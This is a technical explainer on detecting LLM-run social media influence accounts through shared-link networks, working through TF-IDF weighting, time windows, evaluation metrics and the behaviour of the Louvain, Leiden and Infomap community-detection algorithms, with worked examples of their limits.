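# Finding AI-run influence accounts by the links they share: Louvain, Infomap and the limits of clustering by content

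## Shared links as evidence: how a network of accounts is built

Influence accounts are social media accounts run under a false or concealed identity to push an operator's message. The operator may be a government, a political group or a business. For a long time, operators either paid people to write posts or copied the same text across many accounts. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gave them a cheaper option. An LLM-run account is an influence account whose posts are generated by an LLM, which sometimes also picks the topics and posting times. Organic accounts are ordinary accounts whose owners act on their own behalf.

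Language models can produce varied text cheaply, which makes investigators' work harder because many of their tools look for repetition. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) point out that researchers mostly developed and tested their detectors on campaigns that reused the same links, hashtags or wording, whereas a model can word every message differently. Before ChatGPT was released, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) considered an operator who paraphrases messages with GPT-2, an early language model. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, they suggested looking for traces that survive the paraphrase. They were thinking of hashtags, but web links can survive too, because a campaign that wants readers to visit a website has to post its address.

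Investigators connect accounts that share the same links, then use an algorithm, usually Louvain or Infomap, to divide the resulting network into groups. Whether those groups expose LLM-run influence accounts depends a good deal on what "expose" means.

### Four meanings of "expose"

Someone who reports that a link network exposed a set of accounts may be making any of these claims:

1. The algorithm put the accounts into one group.
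2. The group holds those accounts and few or no organic ones.
3. The accounts in the group coordinate.
4. An AI system runs them.

A link network can group a campaign's accounts together whenever they link to the same places. It separates them from organic accounts only if organic accounts seldom share the same links. To check how well the group excludes organic accounts, an investigator needs to know from some other source which accounts belong to the campaign.

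Coordination, meaning accounts acting together toward a shared aim, has to be inferred from link data. The aim may be open or hidden, legitimate or deceptive. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 125 papers, gives the example of teenagers who organised on TikTok in June 2020 to reserve seats at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and leave them empty. They were coordinating, but Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted because they used no fake accounts. Link data can suggest coordination when accounts share more of the same links than independent people would. In *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media*, Weber and Neumann (2021) look for accounts "whose behaviour, though typical in nature, is anomalous in degree". They note that it is especially difficult to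 confirm that a group found this way is really coordinating, because people are bad at judging inauthentic behaviour by eye.

Accounts can share many of the same links without coordinating. Share buttons on news websites generate identical messages, which Pacheco and colleagues list as a source of false positives, and fans of the same team or party read the same pages. Intent is even harder to establish. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Disinformation* that outsiders usually cannot verify it directly, and they recommend accumulating evidence about the content, who the actors are, how they organise, and whether they disclose any of this.

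Link data alone can't show that an AI system runs the accounts. A record of who posted which link doesn't show who wrote the accompanying text, and the pattern of sharing doesn't reveal it either. Pacheco and colleagues compared coordinated accounts with bot-detector scores in three of their case studies, and in two of those studies most of the coordinated accounts scored as human. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) also cites evidence that autonomous LLM agents can reproduce coordination patterns like those of real campaigns. To show that a model runs a group of accounts, an investigator needs other evidence, such as the text of the posts or an AI company's usage records.

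### From posts to a table of accounts and links

Nearly all link networks are built with a general method set out by Pacheco and colleagues. An investigator starts with a conjecture about suspicious behaviour (say, that hidden partners promote the same website), chooses a trace that would reveal it, converts the trace into usable features where necessary, and discards accounts with too little activity to judge. The investigator then decides how to weight the connection between an account and a feature, how to measure the similarity of two accounts, which weak ties to drop, and how to extract groups from what remains. Pacheco and colleagues' five case studies used changes of username, images, sequences of hashtags, reposts and posting times. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) sets out the version for links, which differs only in using links as the features.

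Researchers first collect posts, and the collection rule limits which accounts can appear in the network. Minici, Cinus and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations*, tracked election keywords on X from May to July 2024 and gathered 17.8 million posts from 2.7 million accounts. The link network they built from the May posts had about 2,000 accounts. Researchers also have to decide whether a repost counts as sharing a link. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) counts only links in original posts, while *Entropy-based detection of Twitter echo chambers* (2023) also counts reposts.

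Next the investigator has to reduce the different addresses for each page to one, starting with short links. Services such as bit.ly replace a long address with a brief one that redirects to it, so two accounts can promote the same article through different addresses. The usual remedy is to follow each redirect and record where it ends. *The Shapes of the Fourth Estate During the Pandemic* (2023), a study of news links in pandemic posts on Twitter, found 1.06 million distinct short links from 426 services. 331 of the services always lead to one known site (wapo.st to the Washington Post, for instance), which identifies the website but not the article. For the general-purpose services, the study had to request each address, and 71.3% of those requests succeeded. The other links had timed out or died. An investigator who starts a year after a campaign is likely to lose some links this way.

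Tracking codes, which websites and advertisers append to an address to record where a click came from, cause the same trouble. *SoK* (2025), a review of web tracking, traces the practice to the UTM parameters of Google Analytics in 2005 and to the click identifiers that Google, Meta and Microsoft added later; over 70% of websites now pass user data along in this way. When someone clicks on an article in Facebook, the address gains an "fbclid" code, and if they copy that address into a post, it no longer matches anyone else's. Cutting off everything after the question mark fixes this, and Silva and colleagues do so, but on some sites that part of the address identifies the page. *A Browser Extension for in-place Signaling and Assessment of Misinformation* (2024) makes exceptions for such sites. On YouTube, for example, every standard video link becomes the same link without that part, so thousands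 of unrelated accounts appear to have shared the same video.

### Exact addresses or whole websites

After cleaning the links, the investigator can match exact addresses, which gives a co-URL network, or only the websites they belong to, which gives a co-domain network. Papers don't use these names consistently. For example, *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) describes a "co-URL" network whose columns are domains.

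Grouping links by domain gives more accounts to compare, because many exact addresses have only a handful of sharers. The pandemic study collected 5.0 million distinct addresses from only 155,302 domains, or about 32 addresses per domain. Domains also help detect a campaign that runs its own website and has each account promote a different article there, since those accounts have no exact addresses in common.

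Matching links by domain can connect opposing accounts, because people on all sides link to large websites. *Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019–2020 bushfires* shows this on Twitter, where one camp promoted the claim that arsonists had caused the fires and another tried to debunk it. The two camps separated clearly in the network of exact addresses. In the network of domains, they were connected through the Australian Broadcasting Corporation and the Guardian, because both camps linked to those outlets, though often to different stories. They were also connected through bit.ly, because the network used the link shortener's own domain instead of the pages behind it. Matching by domain therefore helps identify a campaign that links to a website hardly anyone else cites, but makes it harder to isolate one that links to a national newspaper.

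### From shared links to ties

The cleaned data form a table with one row per account and one column per link, and each cell gives how many times the account posted that link. Network researchers call this a bipartite network because it has two kinds of member (accounts and links) and connections only between the two kinds. To get a network of accounts alone, the investigator joins every pair of accounts that have a link in common.

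If k accounts share a link, each of them pairs with the k − 1 others. This counts every pair twice, so the link creates k(k − 1)/2 ties. Ten sharers make 45 ties, 50 make 1,225, and 500 make 124,750. A popular newspaper with 500 sharers can thus contribute more than two thousand times as many ties as a fringe site with ten. Each link also joins all its sharers to one another, so a densely connected group of accounts proves little by itself, since it may come from one article that many people liked.

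Investigators deal with popularity by weighting. TF-IDF, a scheme from document search, multiplies the number of times an account shared a link (the term frequency) by a factor that shrinks as more accounts share the link (the inverse document frequency, or idf). With N accounts in the data, of which n shared the link, the common form is

idf = ln(N / n).

Each account then has a profile, a list of weighted counts with one entry per link. The tie between two accounts is weighted by the cosine similarity of their profiles, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two profiles' lengths. A profile's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity runs from 0 for two accounts with no link in common to 1 for two accounts whose weighted counts are in the same proportions.

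In an example with 1,000 accounts, 10 share links to a fringe site, 50 to a blog and 500 to a newspaper. Accounts A and B each link to the fringe site five times and the newspaper five times. Account C links to the newspaper and the blog five times each.

| | Fringe site | Newspaper | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that share it | 10 | 500 | 50 |
| idf | 4.61 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| Weighted profile of A and of B | 23.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
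| Weighted profile of C | 0 | 3.5 | 15.0 |

A and B have identical profiles, so their similarity is 1 with or without the weighting. A and C share one of the two links each of them posts. On raw counts, the products add up to 25 and each profile has length √50, so their similarity is 25/50, or 0.5. After TF-IDF, the shared newspaper contributes only 3.5 × 3.5, about 12, and the profiles have lengths of about 23.3 and 15.4, so the similarity drops to about 0.03. TF-IDF nearly removes the tie based on a newspaper half the population reads, while the tie between the two fringe-site promoters keeps its full strength.

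The exact formula doesn't matter much. Silva and colleagues use ln(1 + N/n), which penalizes popular links less, and with it A and C come out at about 0.08.

### What the weighting cannot fix

Accounts that link only to the newspaper each have a profile with a single non-zero entry. Dividing by the lengths of the profiles cancels both the idf factor and the number of posts, so any two of these accounts have a cosine similarity of 1, the same as A and B. This holds even if one account posted the newspaper once and the other five hundred times. If 200 of the 500 newspaper sharers cite only that paper, they generate 19,900 ties of maximum weight. A campaign whose accounts also cite only the newspaper has the same ties, and nothing in the link data distinguishes its accounts from the paper's readers.

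TF-IDF has this weakness because it discounts a popular link only relative to the other links in the same account's profile. If the account shares no other links, the discount has no effect. Many links to a popular site can also outweigh the discount. Suppose a campaign account posts the fringe site once and pads its timeline with 50 newspaper links. Its similarity to A, a partner in the same campaign, falls from 1 to about 0.28, while its similarity to an account that shares only newspaper links rises to 0.99. An operator with a language model can produce these filler posts at almost no cost.

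Links to news sites are a common complication. In the election posts that Minici and colleagues collected, the most linked domain was foxnews.com, with 43,964 links, and the New York Times, the New York Post and CNN were all in the top ten. Accounts' activity also affects how similar they look. Silva and colleagues used a null model (a randomised version of the data) to work out how similar two equally active accounts would be by chance in one hashtag dataset. The median similarity was about 0.2 for accounts with ten hashtag uses and above 0.9 for accounts with 500.

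A partial remedy is to require more evidence per account. Silva and colleagues keep only accounts with at least ten relevant posts, then only items that at least ten accounts used, then only accounts with at least ten distinct items left. This removes the newspaper-only accounts, but also many of the accounts the investigator is looking for. Across nine Twitter datasets with known influence campaigns, about 4,900 of some 9,800 campaign accounts passed the filters on reposts, hashtags or links. In one Iranian campaign, only 227 of 2,519 passed. The rule about items also makes small operations harder to find, because it excludes a website that only nine accounts promote, even though that may be the most informative link in the data.

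### Dropping weak ties

Even with good weights, most ties in a link network are weak, so investigators remove them before looking for groups. Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 0.5% of ties in their study of reposts. Others also remove accounts with low eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for accounts with strong ties to other well-connected accounts. They expect members of a campaign to resemble many of their partners at once, and an ordinary reader to resemble only a few people slightly.

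No theory justifies any particular cut-off. Mannocci and colleagues call most thresholds arbitrary and say that a value from one dataset seldom suits another, because the weights are distributed differently. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) takes a more careful approach, testing many combinations of cut-offs for ties and for accounts and validating the method on 26 campaigns with known members and a control group of organic users. This gives the choice some basis in evidence, provided that the next campaign behaves like the past ones. A percentile rule has the further problem that every dataset has a strongest 0.5%, even one with no campaign in it.

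After the cut, the investigator extracts groups. Pacheco and colleagues mostly used connected components, which are sets of accounts linked to one another, directly or through other accounts, by the surviving ties. If the cut removes fewer ties, the whole network may remain connected, and a partitioning algorithm then has to divide it into groups. Louvain does this by comparing the number of ties inside groups with the number expected by chance, while Infomap tracks where a random walk on the network tends to stay. Louvain is by far the more common in the studies that Mannocci and colleagues tabulate.

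### Adding a time window

The method described so far does not use the time of a post, so two accounts that shared an article eight months apart get the same tie as two that shared it in the same minute. A time window allows a tie only when both accounts posted the link within a set interval. Giglietto and Righetti applied one to Facebook pages and groups that shared the same Italian political news within a very short period before the 2018 and 2019 elections.

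The time window matters most for popular links. If 500 accounts share an article at random moments across a day, only about 870 of the 124,750 possible pairs fall within five minutes of each other. Ten campaign accounts that post within the same five minutes keep all 45 of their ties. Real readers are less evenly spread, because they arrive in bursts when news breaks. The bushfire study, which used a ten-minute window for links, found tightly connected groups of accounts that might have reflected coordination or mere popularity.

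The time windows that Mannocci and colleagues tabulate range from one second to 11 days. *Do you hear the people sing?* uses five minutes because longer windows admit more coincidence and create chains, in which one user pairs with a second, the second with a third, and soon unrelated users belong to one enormous cluster. If consecutive windows don't overlap, two posts a few seconds apart can fall on either side of a boundary and produce no tie.

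A short time window catches careless operators, but *Coordinated link sharing on Facebook* (2025) calls post timing "trivially easy to change", and an LLM-run account that picks its own hours may never post in step with its partners. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* therefore allows gaps of up to 100 minutes, on the expectation that operators who mimic real users will spread their posts out. The longer window lets in some of the coincidental matches that the time limit was meant to exclude.

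### Measuring success

When investigators know which accounts belong to a campaign, they can score how well a method finds them, and four measures are common. Recall is the share of the campaign's accounts that the method finds. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign. Average precision is calculated from a ranked list of suspects by averaging the precision at each position where a campaign account appears. ROC-AUC is the chance that the method ranks a random campaign account above a random organic one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

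Recall within a single group measures how many of the influence accounts were grouped together, and precision measures how well the group excludes organic accounts. Neither measures whether a machine wrote the posts.

ROC-AUC can make a method look better than it is when campaign accounts are rare, as they usually are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 accounts belong to a campaign and a detector ranks 40 organic accounts above all ten. Each campaign account still outranks 950 of the 990 organic ones, so ROC-AUC is 0.96. But an investigator working down the list would check 40 organic accounts before reaching the first campaign account, and average precision is only about 0.12.

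The labels need to be checked as carefully as the scores. Pacheco and colleagues defined precision as the share of flagged accounts that really coordinate, so flagging a coordinated group of honest activists would count as a success. The same result would count as an error in a study that takes its labels from a platform's list of influence accounts. Silva and colleagues note that platform lists do not show which accounts worked together directly. The lists also favor campaigns that platforms already know how to catch, which may be only a small part of those written by language models.

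## Louvain: grouping accounts by modularity

Louvain searches for the division of the network with the highest modularity, a score that compares the ties inside groups with the ties expected by chance. Network researchers call the resulting groups communities, meaning that their members have stronger ties to each other than to everyone else.

### The modularity score

For a network with weighted ties, Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, define modularity in a way that amounts to

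Q = (1/2W) Σ [A_ij − k_i k_j / 2W] δ(c_i, c_j).

The sum runs over all pairs of accounts i and j. A_ij is the weight of the tie between them, here their cosine similarity. An account's strength, k_i, is the sum of the weights of its ties, and W is the total weight of the ties in the network. The strengths of all accounts add up to 2W, because every tie counts toward two accounts. The last factor, δ(c_i, c_j), equals 1 if i and j are in the same community and 0 otherwise, so only pairs inside a community affect the score.

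The term k_i k_j / 2W is the tie weight expected between accounts i and j if every tie were cut in the middle and the loose ends rejoined at random. Account j has k_j of the 2W units of loose ends, so on average a fraction k_j / 2W of i's strength would go to j. If i has strength 20 and j has strength 10 in a network with W = 1,000, the expected tie weight is 0.1. Putting the two in one community raises modularity if their actual tie is stronger than 0.1 and lowers it if the tie is weaker.

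Adding up the terms one community at a time gives a form that is easier to calculate with:

Q = Σ [w_c / W − (K_c / 2W)²],

where w_c is the tie weight inside community c and K_c is the combined strength of its members. A single community containing the whole network scores 1 − 1 = 0, and no division ever quite reaches 1.

### How the algorithm searches

A large network has too many possible divisions to check them all. Blondel and colleagues, most of them then at the university in Louvain-la-Neuve, Belgium, found a shortcut that divided a network of 118 million web pages in 152 minutes.

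Louvain starts with every account in a community of its own. It takes the accounts one at a time, lifts each out of its community and calculates how much modularity would rise if the account joined each of its neighbours' communities. For an account i and a community C, the gain is

ΔQ = (1/W) [k_i,C − k_i K_C / 2W],

where k_i,C is the total weight of i's ties to members of C. The account joins the community with the largest gain, which may be the one it came from. Louvain keeps going through the accounts until no single move raises the score.

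Suppose a network has W = 1,000,000 and two campaign accounts, each with strength 17.1, are joined by a tie of 0.9. The chance term is 17.1² / 2,000,000, or about 0.00015, so it hardly reduces the gain. Early in the run, accounts therefore join whichever accounts they resemble most. The chance term starts to matter as communities grow. For the same account and a community with a combined strength of 100,000, it is 0.855, so joining raises modularity only if the account's ties to the community total more than 0.855.

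In the second phase, Louvain turns each community into a single node. The tie between two nodes is the sum of the ties between their members, and the ties inside a community become a loop from the node to itself. The first phase then runs again on the smaller network, this time moving whole communities. The two phases alternate until modularity stops improving. On a well-known network of 34 karate club members, the first pass produces six communities, the second reduces them to four, and the third changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

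### One run is not enough

The result depends on the order in which Louvain visits the accounts, which most implementations pick at random. In preliminary tests, Blondel and colleagues found that the order made little difference to the final score. It can still greatly change which accounts are grouped together, because very different divisions can have nearly the same modularity. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) describes a network of 20 equally strong groups with few ties between them. Wrongly merging two of the groups lowers modularity by at most 0.005. Even if the groups form a simple chain, there are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, ways to combine neighbouring groups into larger ones. In three real networks of chemical reactions in bacteria, high-scoring divisions differed even in their largest communities.

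Louvain also usually misses the division with the highest modularity. *Heuristic Modularity Maximization Algorithms for Community Detection Rarely Return an Optimal Partition* (2023) compared eight algorithms, including Louvain, with exact solutions and found that they rarely reached the optimum.

An investigator can deal with some of this by running Louvain many times and recording how often each pair of accounts is placed in the same community. *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework* (2021), a guide for brain researchers, describes this approach and how to combine the results into a single consensus division. Twenty accounts that stay together in 98 of 100 runs are a better lead than twenty that were grouped together only once. But repetition only removes the effects of chance in the search. If the wrong grouping has higher modularity than the right one, all 100 runs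 may produce it.

### Badly connected communities and the Leiden algorithm

Louvain can also return communities whose members are poorly connected or not connected at all. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2019), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, trace the problem to nodes that bridge parts of a community. Suppose Louvain has grouped two circles of accounts that have no links in common with each other, along with one busy account that has links in common with both. The busy account may later move to another community because more of its neighbours have gathered there. The two circles are then disconnected within their community, but each member still has its strongest ties there, so no single account moves. Louvain doesn't consider moving one circle as a group, and it can't split the community after turning it into a single node. An investigator who doesn't check the result could attribute accounts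 to a campaign with which they share no links.

Traag and colleagues measured how often this happens in six large networks. They counted a community as badly connected if splitting it would raise modularity, which gives a minimum figure. After one run of Louvain, 23% of communities were badly connected in a network of Amazon products, 16% in one based on DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and 14% in one of British web pages. Usually about 1% were completely disconnected. Some users run Louvain again, starting from its previous result. This raised modularity but also increased the share of disconnected communities, to 16% in the DBLP network, and of badly connected ones, to 25% in the Amazon network.

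The Leiden algorithm adds a step to Louvain between moving the nodes and merging them. Within each community, it starts over with every node on its own and joins nodes only if they are well connected to the rest of the community. A poorly connected community comes out of this step in several pieces, and Leiden turns each piece into a separate node for the next round. The pieces begin that round in the same community, but they can now move to different ones.

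Traag and colleagues prove that every community Leiden returns is connected, though it may still be badly connected. After one iteration, Leiden had a higher share of badly connected communities than Louvain. That share fell with each further iteration, so an investigator who uses Leiden should run several. Leiden was also faster than Louvain on all six networks, by up to 20 times. There is little reason to prefer Louvain for new work, but Leiden normally maximizes modularity too, so it has the problem described next.

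### The resolution limit

Louvain can merge a campaign's accounts into a larger community even when they form a clear group, because the merge raises modularity. Fortunato and Barthélemy showed in *Resolution limit in community detection* that this happens to groups below a certain size, which depends on the whole network.

The derivation takes only a few lines. Let two groups have combined strengths K1 and K2, internal tie weights w1 and w2, and a total weight of w12 between them. As separate communities they contribute

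w1/W + w2/W − (K1/2W)² − (K2/2W)²

to modularity. As one community they contribute

(w1 + w2 + w12)/W − ((K1 + K2)/2W)².

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves

ΔQ = w12/W − K1K2/2W².

Merging therefore raises modularity whenever

w12 > K1K2 / 2W.

The internal weights w1 and w2 cancel out. As Good and colleagues emphasize, how tightly knit the two groups are doesn't affect whether they merge once their combined strengths are fixed. The result does depend on W, the weight of the entire network. Adding a million unrelated accounts to the data increases W and lowers the threshold for merging, even though the two groups haven't changed.

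Suppose a campaign has 20 accounts and every pair has a similarity of 0.9. Each account has 19 such ties, so its strength is 17.1, and the campaign's combined strength is K1 = 342. The network has W = 1,000,000 and also contains an organic group with K2 = 1,000. The threshold for merging the two groups is 342 × 1,000 / 2,000,000, or about 0.17, and it applies to the total similarity of all pairs across them. In the earlier example of TF-IDF weighting, two accounts that had only a national newspaper in common had a similarity of about 0.03. If the organic group has 50 members, there are 1,000 pairs between it and the campaign, and six pairs at 0.03 are enough to merge the groups despite the 190 strong ties inside the campaign.

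Fortunato and Barthélemy illustrate the limit with a ring of cliques, groups whose members all have ties to one another. Each clique has five accounts, a single tie connects it to the next, and all ties have weight 1. Anyone looking at a drawing of the ring would call each clique a community. With 30 cliques, however, modularity is higher when neighbouring cliques are merged into pairs (0.888) than when each clique is its own community (0.876).

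The merging rule explains why. A clique has ten internal ties and two outgoing ones, so its strength is 22. With n cliques, the network has 11n ties, and the threshold is 22 × 22 / 22n, or 22/n. The single tie between two neighbours exceeds this when there are more than 22 cliques. By the formula of Good and colleagues, groups of three cliques have higher modularity than pairs when there are more than 66. Under the map equation, the score that Infomap uses, the 30 cliques stay separate.

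Real networks are often large enough for the limit to matter. Fortunato and Barthélemy estimate that a community with fewer than about √(2L) internal ties, where L is the number of ties in the network, could be several smaller ones merged together. They looked at a network of 409,687 products on Amazon that other researchers had divided into 1,684 communities by maximizing modularity. More than 95% of the communities had fewer internal ties than that.

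Weighted networks don't always suffer from the limit, though. Good and colleagues took a set of cliques and spread each one's outgoing weight evenly over all the others instead of concentrating it on two neighbours. Merging cliques then never raises modularity, however many there are. Nor does merging a campaign with another group if the campaign's stray similarity is spread across the network in proportion to each group's strength, because the weight going to any one group then stays below the threshold. The risk of merging comes from stray similarity concentrated on one group. For example, a campaign that pads its posts with articles from a single partisan website is likely to end up in the same community as that site's readers.

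### What the remedies cost

The most common remedy is a resolution parameter, γ, that multiplies the chance term in the modularity formula. The threshold for merging becomes γK1K2/2W, so a higher γ keeps smaller groups apart. If the 20-account campaign has a total stray similarity of 2 with its neighbour, γ has to be about 12 to separate them.

Raising γ also breaks up large communities. If a community whose members all have equally strong ties to one another is cut in half, the cut severs about a quarter of the community's combined strength K, while the chance term between the halves is γ(K/2)²/2W. Splitting therefore increases modularity once γ exceeds 2W/K. At γ = 12, this breaks up any community with more than a twelfth of the network's total strength, even one with no internal divisions. An investigator would find the campaign, but also pieces of ordinary readerships that look like separate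 groups.

Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011) found in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* that when communities vary widely in size, no value of γ avoids both merging small communities and splitting large ones. Xiang and Hu (2011) report in *Limitation of multi-resolution methods in community detection* that large communities may break up before small ones become visible. Link networks are likely to have this problem, since a campaign of 20 accounts may share a network with a newspaper's many thousands of readers.

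Another option, which requires no extra computation, is to look at the communities from Louvain's earlier passes. On the ring of 30 cliques, the first pass finds the cliques correctly and the second merges them into pairs. Blondel and colleagues suggested that users could examine these smaller communities, although they had checked the accuracy of only the final pass. *Community detection in networks* (2016), a user guide, reports later tests on artificial networks in which the communities from the first pass matched the true ones far better than those from the final pass, and were nearly as accurate as Infomap's. However, the earlier passes produce many more communities to examine, and the output doesn't indicate which pass is right for a given campaign.

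Investigators can also rerun the algorithm on each community separately, which works because W is then smaller. Suppose the campaign and its organic neighbour have no ties to anyone else. Their total weight is only about 671, so the merging threshold rises from 0.17 to about 255, and the campaign separates easily. When Fortunato and Barthélemy did this with five real networks, the number of communities rose from 9 to 57 in a network of yeast genes and from 4 to 15 in a worm's nervous system.

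They caution that the procedure is "not safe" because it ignores every tie that leaves the community and needs a rule for when to stop, since maximizing modularity can nearly always split a community further. Ruan and Zhang use a statistical test to decide whether a community really has parts, as Chen, Kuzmin and Szymanski (2015) describe in *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants*. Without such a test, an investigator who keeps dividing will eventually get a small group that looks suspicious from any set of accounts.

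Finally, Louvain and Leiden can maximize a different score, such as the Constant Potts Model that Traag and colleagues discuss, which replaces the chance term with a fixed threshold. Two groups merge only if the average similarity between their members exceeds the threshold, however large the network is. With a threshold of 0.3, the campaign and its 50 neighbours would need a total stray similarity of 300 to merge. But the investigator has to choose the threshold, and an operator can push a campaign's similarity below it. In the earlier example, the account that padded its timeline with 50 newspaper links had a similarity of only 0.28 to its partner.

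### Communities in random networks

A high modularity score doesn't prove that a network contains real groups. Fortunato and Barthélemy mention a rule of thumb that a score above 0.3 or 0.4 is usually a clear sign of them, but purely random networks can also score that high.

Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral consider a network of 200 nodes in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, where every pair of nodes has a 2% chance of a tie. The network has about 400 ties and no built-in groups. If the nodes are divided at random into seven equal groups, each group contains about eight ties. But there are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that one of them typically has about 36 ties per group. By their formula, this division has a modularity of about 0.49. An algorithm that searches for the highest modularity will look for this kind of lucky division.

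Random networks can have high modularity, especially when they are sparse. *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) reviews the mathematical results. In a large random network, the highest possible modularity is close to 1 if nodes have one tie or fewer on average. As the average number of ties, d, grows, the maximum falls roughly in proportion to 1/√d and stays below 3.06/√d. With an average of 100 ties per account, it is at most about 0.31. An investigator who keeps only the strongest 0.5% of ties makes the network much sparser, which can raise modularity even if there is no campaign in the data.

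A modularity score should therefore be compared with the score of the best division the algorithm can find in a randomized network. McDiarmid and Skerman warn against comparing it with the score of a random division of the same network. Random divisions score below zero on average, so almost any division looks good by comparison.

In a link network, each link joins all its sharers to one another, so even people who pick links independently produce tight clusters. Shuffling the ties between accounts to make a random baseline would destroy these clusters, and the real network would look unusually modular by comparison. It is better to shuffle which accounts shared which links, rebuild the network from the shuffled table and run Louvain on that.

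If the real network still scores higher, the accounts did not choose their links at random, but ordinary readers don't choose links at random either. Blondel and colleagues ran Louvain on the calls of 2.6 million customers of a Belgian mobile phone company and got a modularity of 0.769. In all but one of the 36 communities with more than 10,000 customers, at least 85% of customers spoke the same language, either French or Dutch. These were real communities that formed without an organizer, because people mostly phone others who speak their language.

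## Infomap: grouping accounts by the map equation

Infomap scores a division of the network by how short a description of a random walk it allows. The walker starts at one account and keeps stepping to another, and is more likely to follow stronger ties. If a group of accounts has strong ties inside and weak ties to everyone else, the walker stays there for a long time, and the walk can be described more briefly by treating those accounts as a group.

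Rosvall and Bergstrom (2008), in *Maps of random walks on complex networks reveal community structure*, compare the code words to street names. American cities have different names, but most have a Main Street, and this rarely confuses anyone because most trips stay within one city. Likewise, a description of a random walk can reuse the same short code words in every community if it marks each move between communities. A step inside a community takes one code word, while a step to a different community takes three: one for the exit, one for the new community's name and one for the account where the walker lands.

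In one example, a walker takes 71 steps on a network of 25 nodes. If all code words are the same length, each step needs five bits (binary digits), or 355 bits in all. Giving shorter code words to the nodes that the walker visits most often reduces the total to 314 bits. Dividing the network into four communities and reusing code words across communities reduces it to 243 bits.

### The map equation

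Infomap doesn't need to write out any code words, because information theory gives the shortest possible average length. If events occur with probabilities x₁, x₂ and so on, the average code word can't be shorter than their entropy, H = −Σ x log₂ x. The map equation uses this to calculate the average number of bits per step, L, for a given division:

L = q H(Q) + Σ p_c H(P_c).

The sum runs over all communities c, and the terms are:

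- q, the probability that the walker changes community on any one step;
- H(Q), the entropy of the communities' names, where Q gives the relative rates at which the walker enters each community;
- p_c, the share of steps that end in community c plus the probability of leaving it on any one step;
- H(P_c), the entropy of movements within community c, where P_c gives the relative rates of visits to each member and of exits.

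The first term is the description length for moves between communities, and the second is the description length for moves within them. Small communities reduce the second term because they have few members to tell apart, but the walker leaves them more often, which raises the first.

*The map equation* (Rosvall, Axelsson and Bergstrom, 2009) shows that in an undirected weighted network, these rates can be calculated directly from the tie weights. As before, k_i is the strength of account i and W is the total tie weight. The walker spends a fraction k_i / 2W of its steps at account i. If B_c is the total weight of the ties from community c to other communities, the walker leaves c on a fraction B_c / 2W of its steps, and p_c = (K_c + B_c) / 2W.

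In the ring of 30 five-account cliques, modularity is higher when neighbouring cliques are merged, but the map equation favours keeping them separate. Each clique has a strength of 22, including two outgoing ties, and the network's total strength, 2W, is 660. The walker therefore leaves its clique on 2/22, or one in 11, of its steps.

| Division of the ring | Bits for moves between communities | Bits for moves within communities | Total bits per step |
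|---|---|---|---|
| Every account alone | 7.22 | 2.00 | 9.22 |
| 30 separate cliques | 0.45 | 2.76 | 3.21 |
| 15 merged pairs | 0.18 | 3.58 | 3.76 |
| One community | 0 | 7.22 | 7.22 |

Merging the cliques into pairs saves 0.27 bits on moves between communities but adds 0.82 bits to moves within them, since each community now has ten accounts to tell apart instead of five. Infomap therefore keeps the cliques separate.

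### How Infomap searches

Infomap's core search is the same as Louvain's, except that each move must shorten the description instead of raising modularity. Rosvall and colleagues added two steps that let merged communities separate again. One step divides each community into smaller parts and lets the parts move. The other lets single accounts move again. Infomap alternates between these steps while L keeps falling, then starts over and keeps the best result from all runs. Rosvall and colleagues recommend 100 or more restarts if time permits.

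Investigators should also record which version of Infomap they ran. Map Equation (2026), the team that maintains it, released version 2.16 on October 27, 2026, and said it made the results more correct.

### A much weaker resolution limit

The map equation can also merge real communities, but usually only in far larger networks. On a ring of n cliques, the cost of moves within communities stays at 2.76 bits for separate cliques and 3.58 for pairs, however long the ring is. The cost of moves between communities grows, because more communities need longer names. It is (1/11) log₂ n for separate cliques and (1/22) log₂(n/2) for pairs. Merging all the cliques into pairs gives a shorter description when

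(1/22)(log₂ n + 1) > 0.8183,

where 0.8183 is the extra cost within communities, to four decimal places. This happens beyond roughly 131,000 cliques. Merging a single pair starts to pay a little earlier, at about 97,000. For modularity, the figure was 22.

Kawamoto and Rosvall (2014), in *Estimating the resolution limit of the map equation in community detection*, derived a general estimate. Suppose two equal groups each have l internal ties, with one tie between them and one tie each to the rest of the network. Merging them shortens the description when

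4^l / (l + 1) < C,

approximately, where C is the number of ties between communities in the whole network. Each additional internal tie makes the left side almost four times larger, so even modest groups are safe in very large networks. The total number of ties doesn't appear in the formula, so unlike with modularity, adding unrelated accounts has no effect on the decision as long as their ties stay inside their own communities.

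The difference is large in the earlier example of a 20-account campaign beside a 50-account organic group. Modularity merged them once the total stray similarity between them exceeded 0.17. Suppose the organic group also has ties totalling 100 to other communities, and ties between communities total 200,000 across the network. The map equation then favours merging only when the stray similarity reaches about 35. Even if all 1,000 pairs across the two groups had a similarity of 0.03, about what a shared newspaper contributed in the TF-IDF example, the total would be 30 and the campaign would stay separate.

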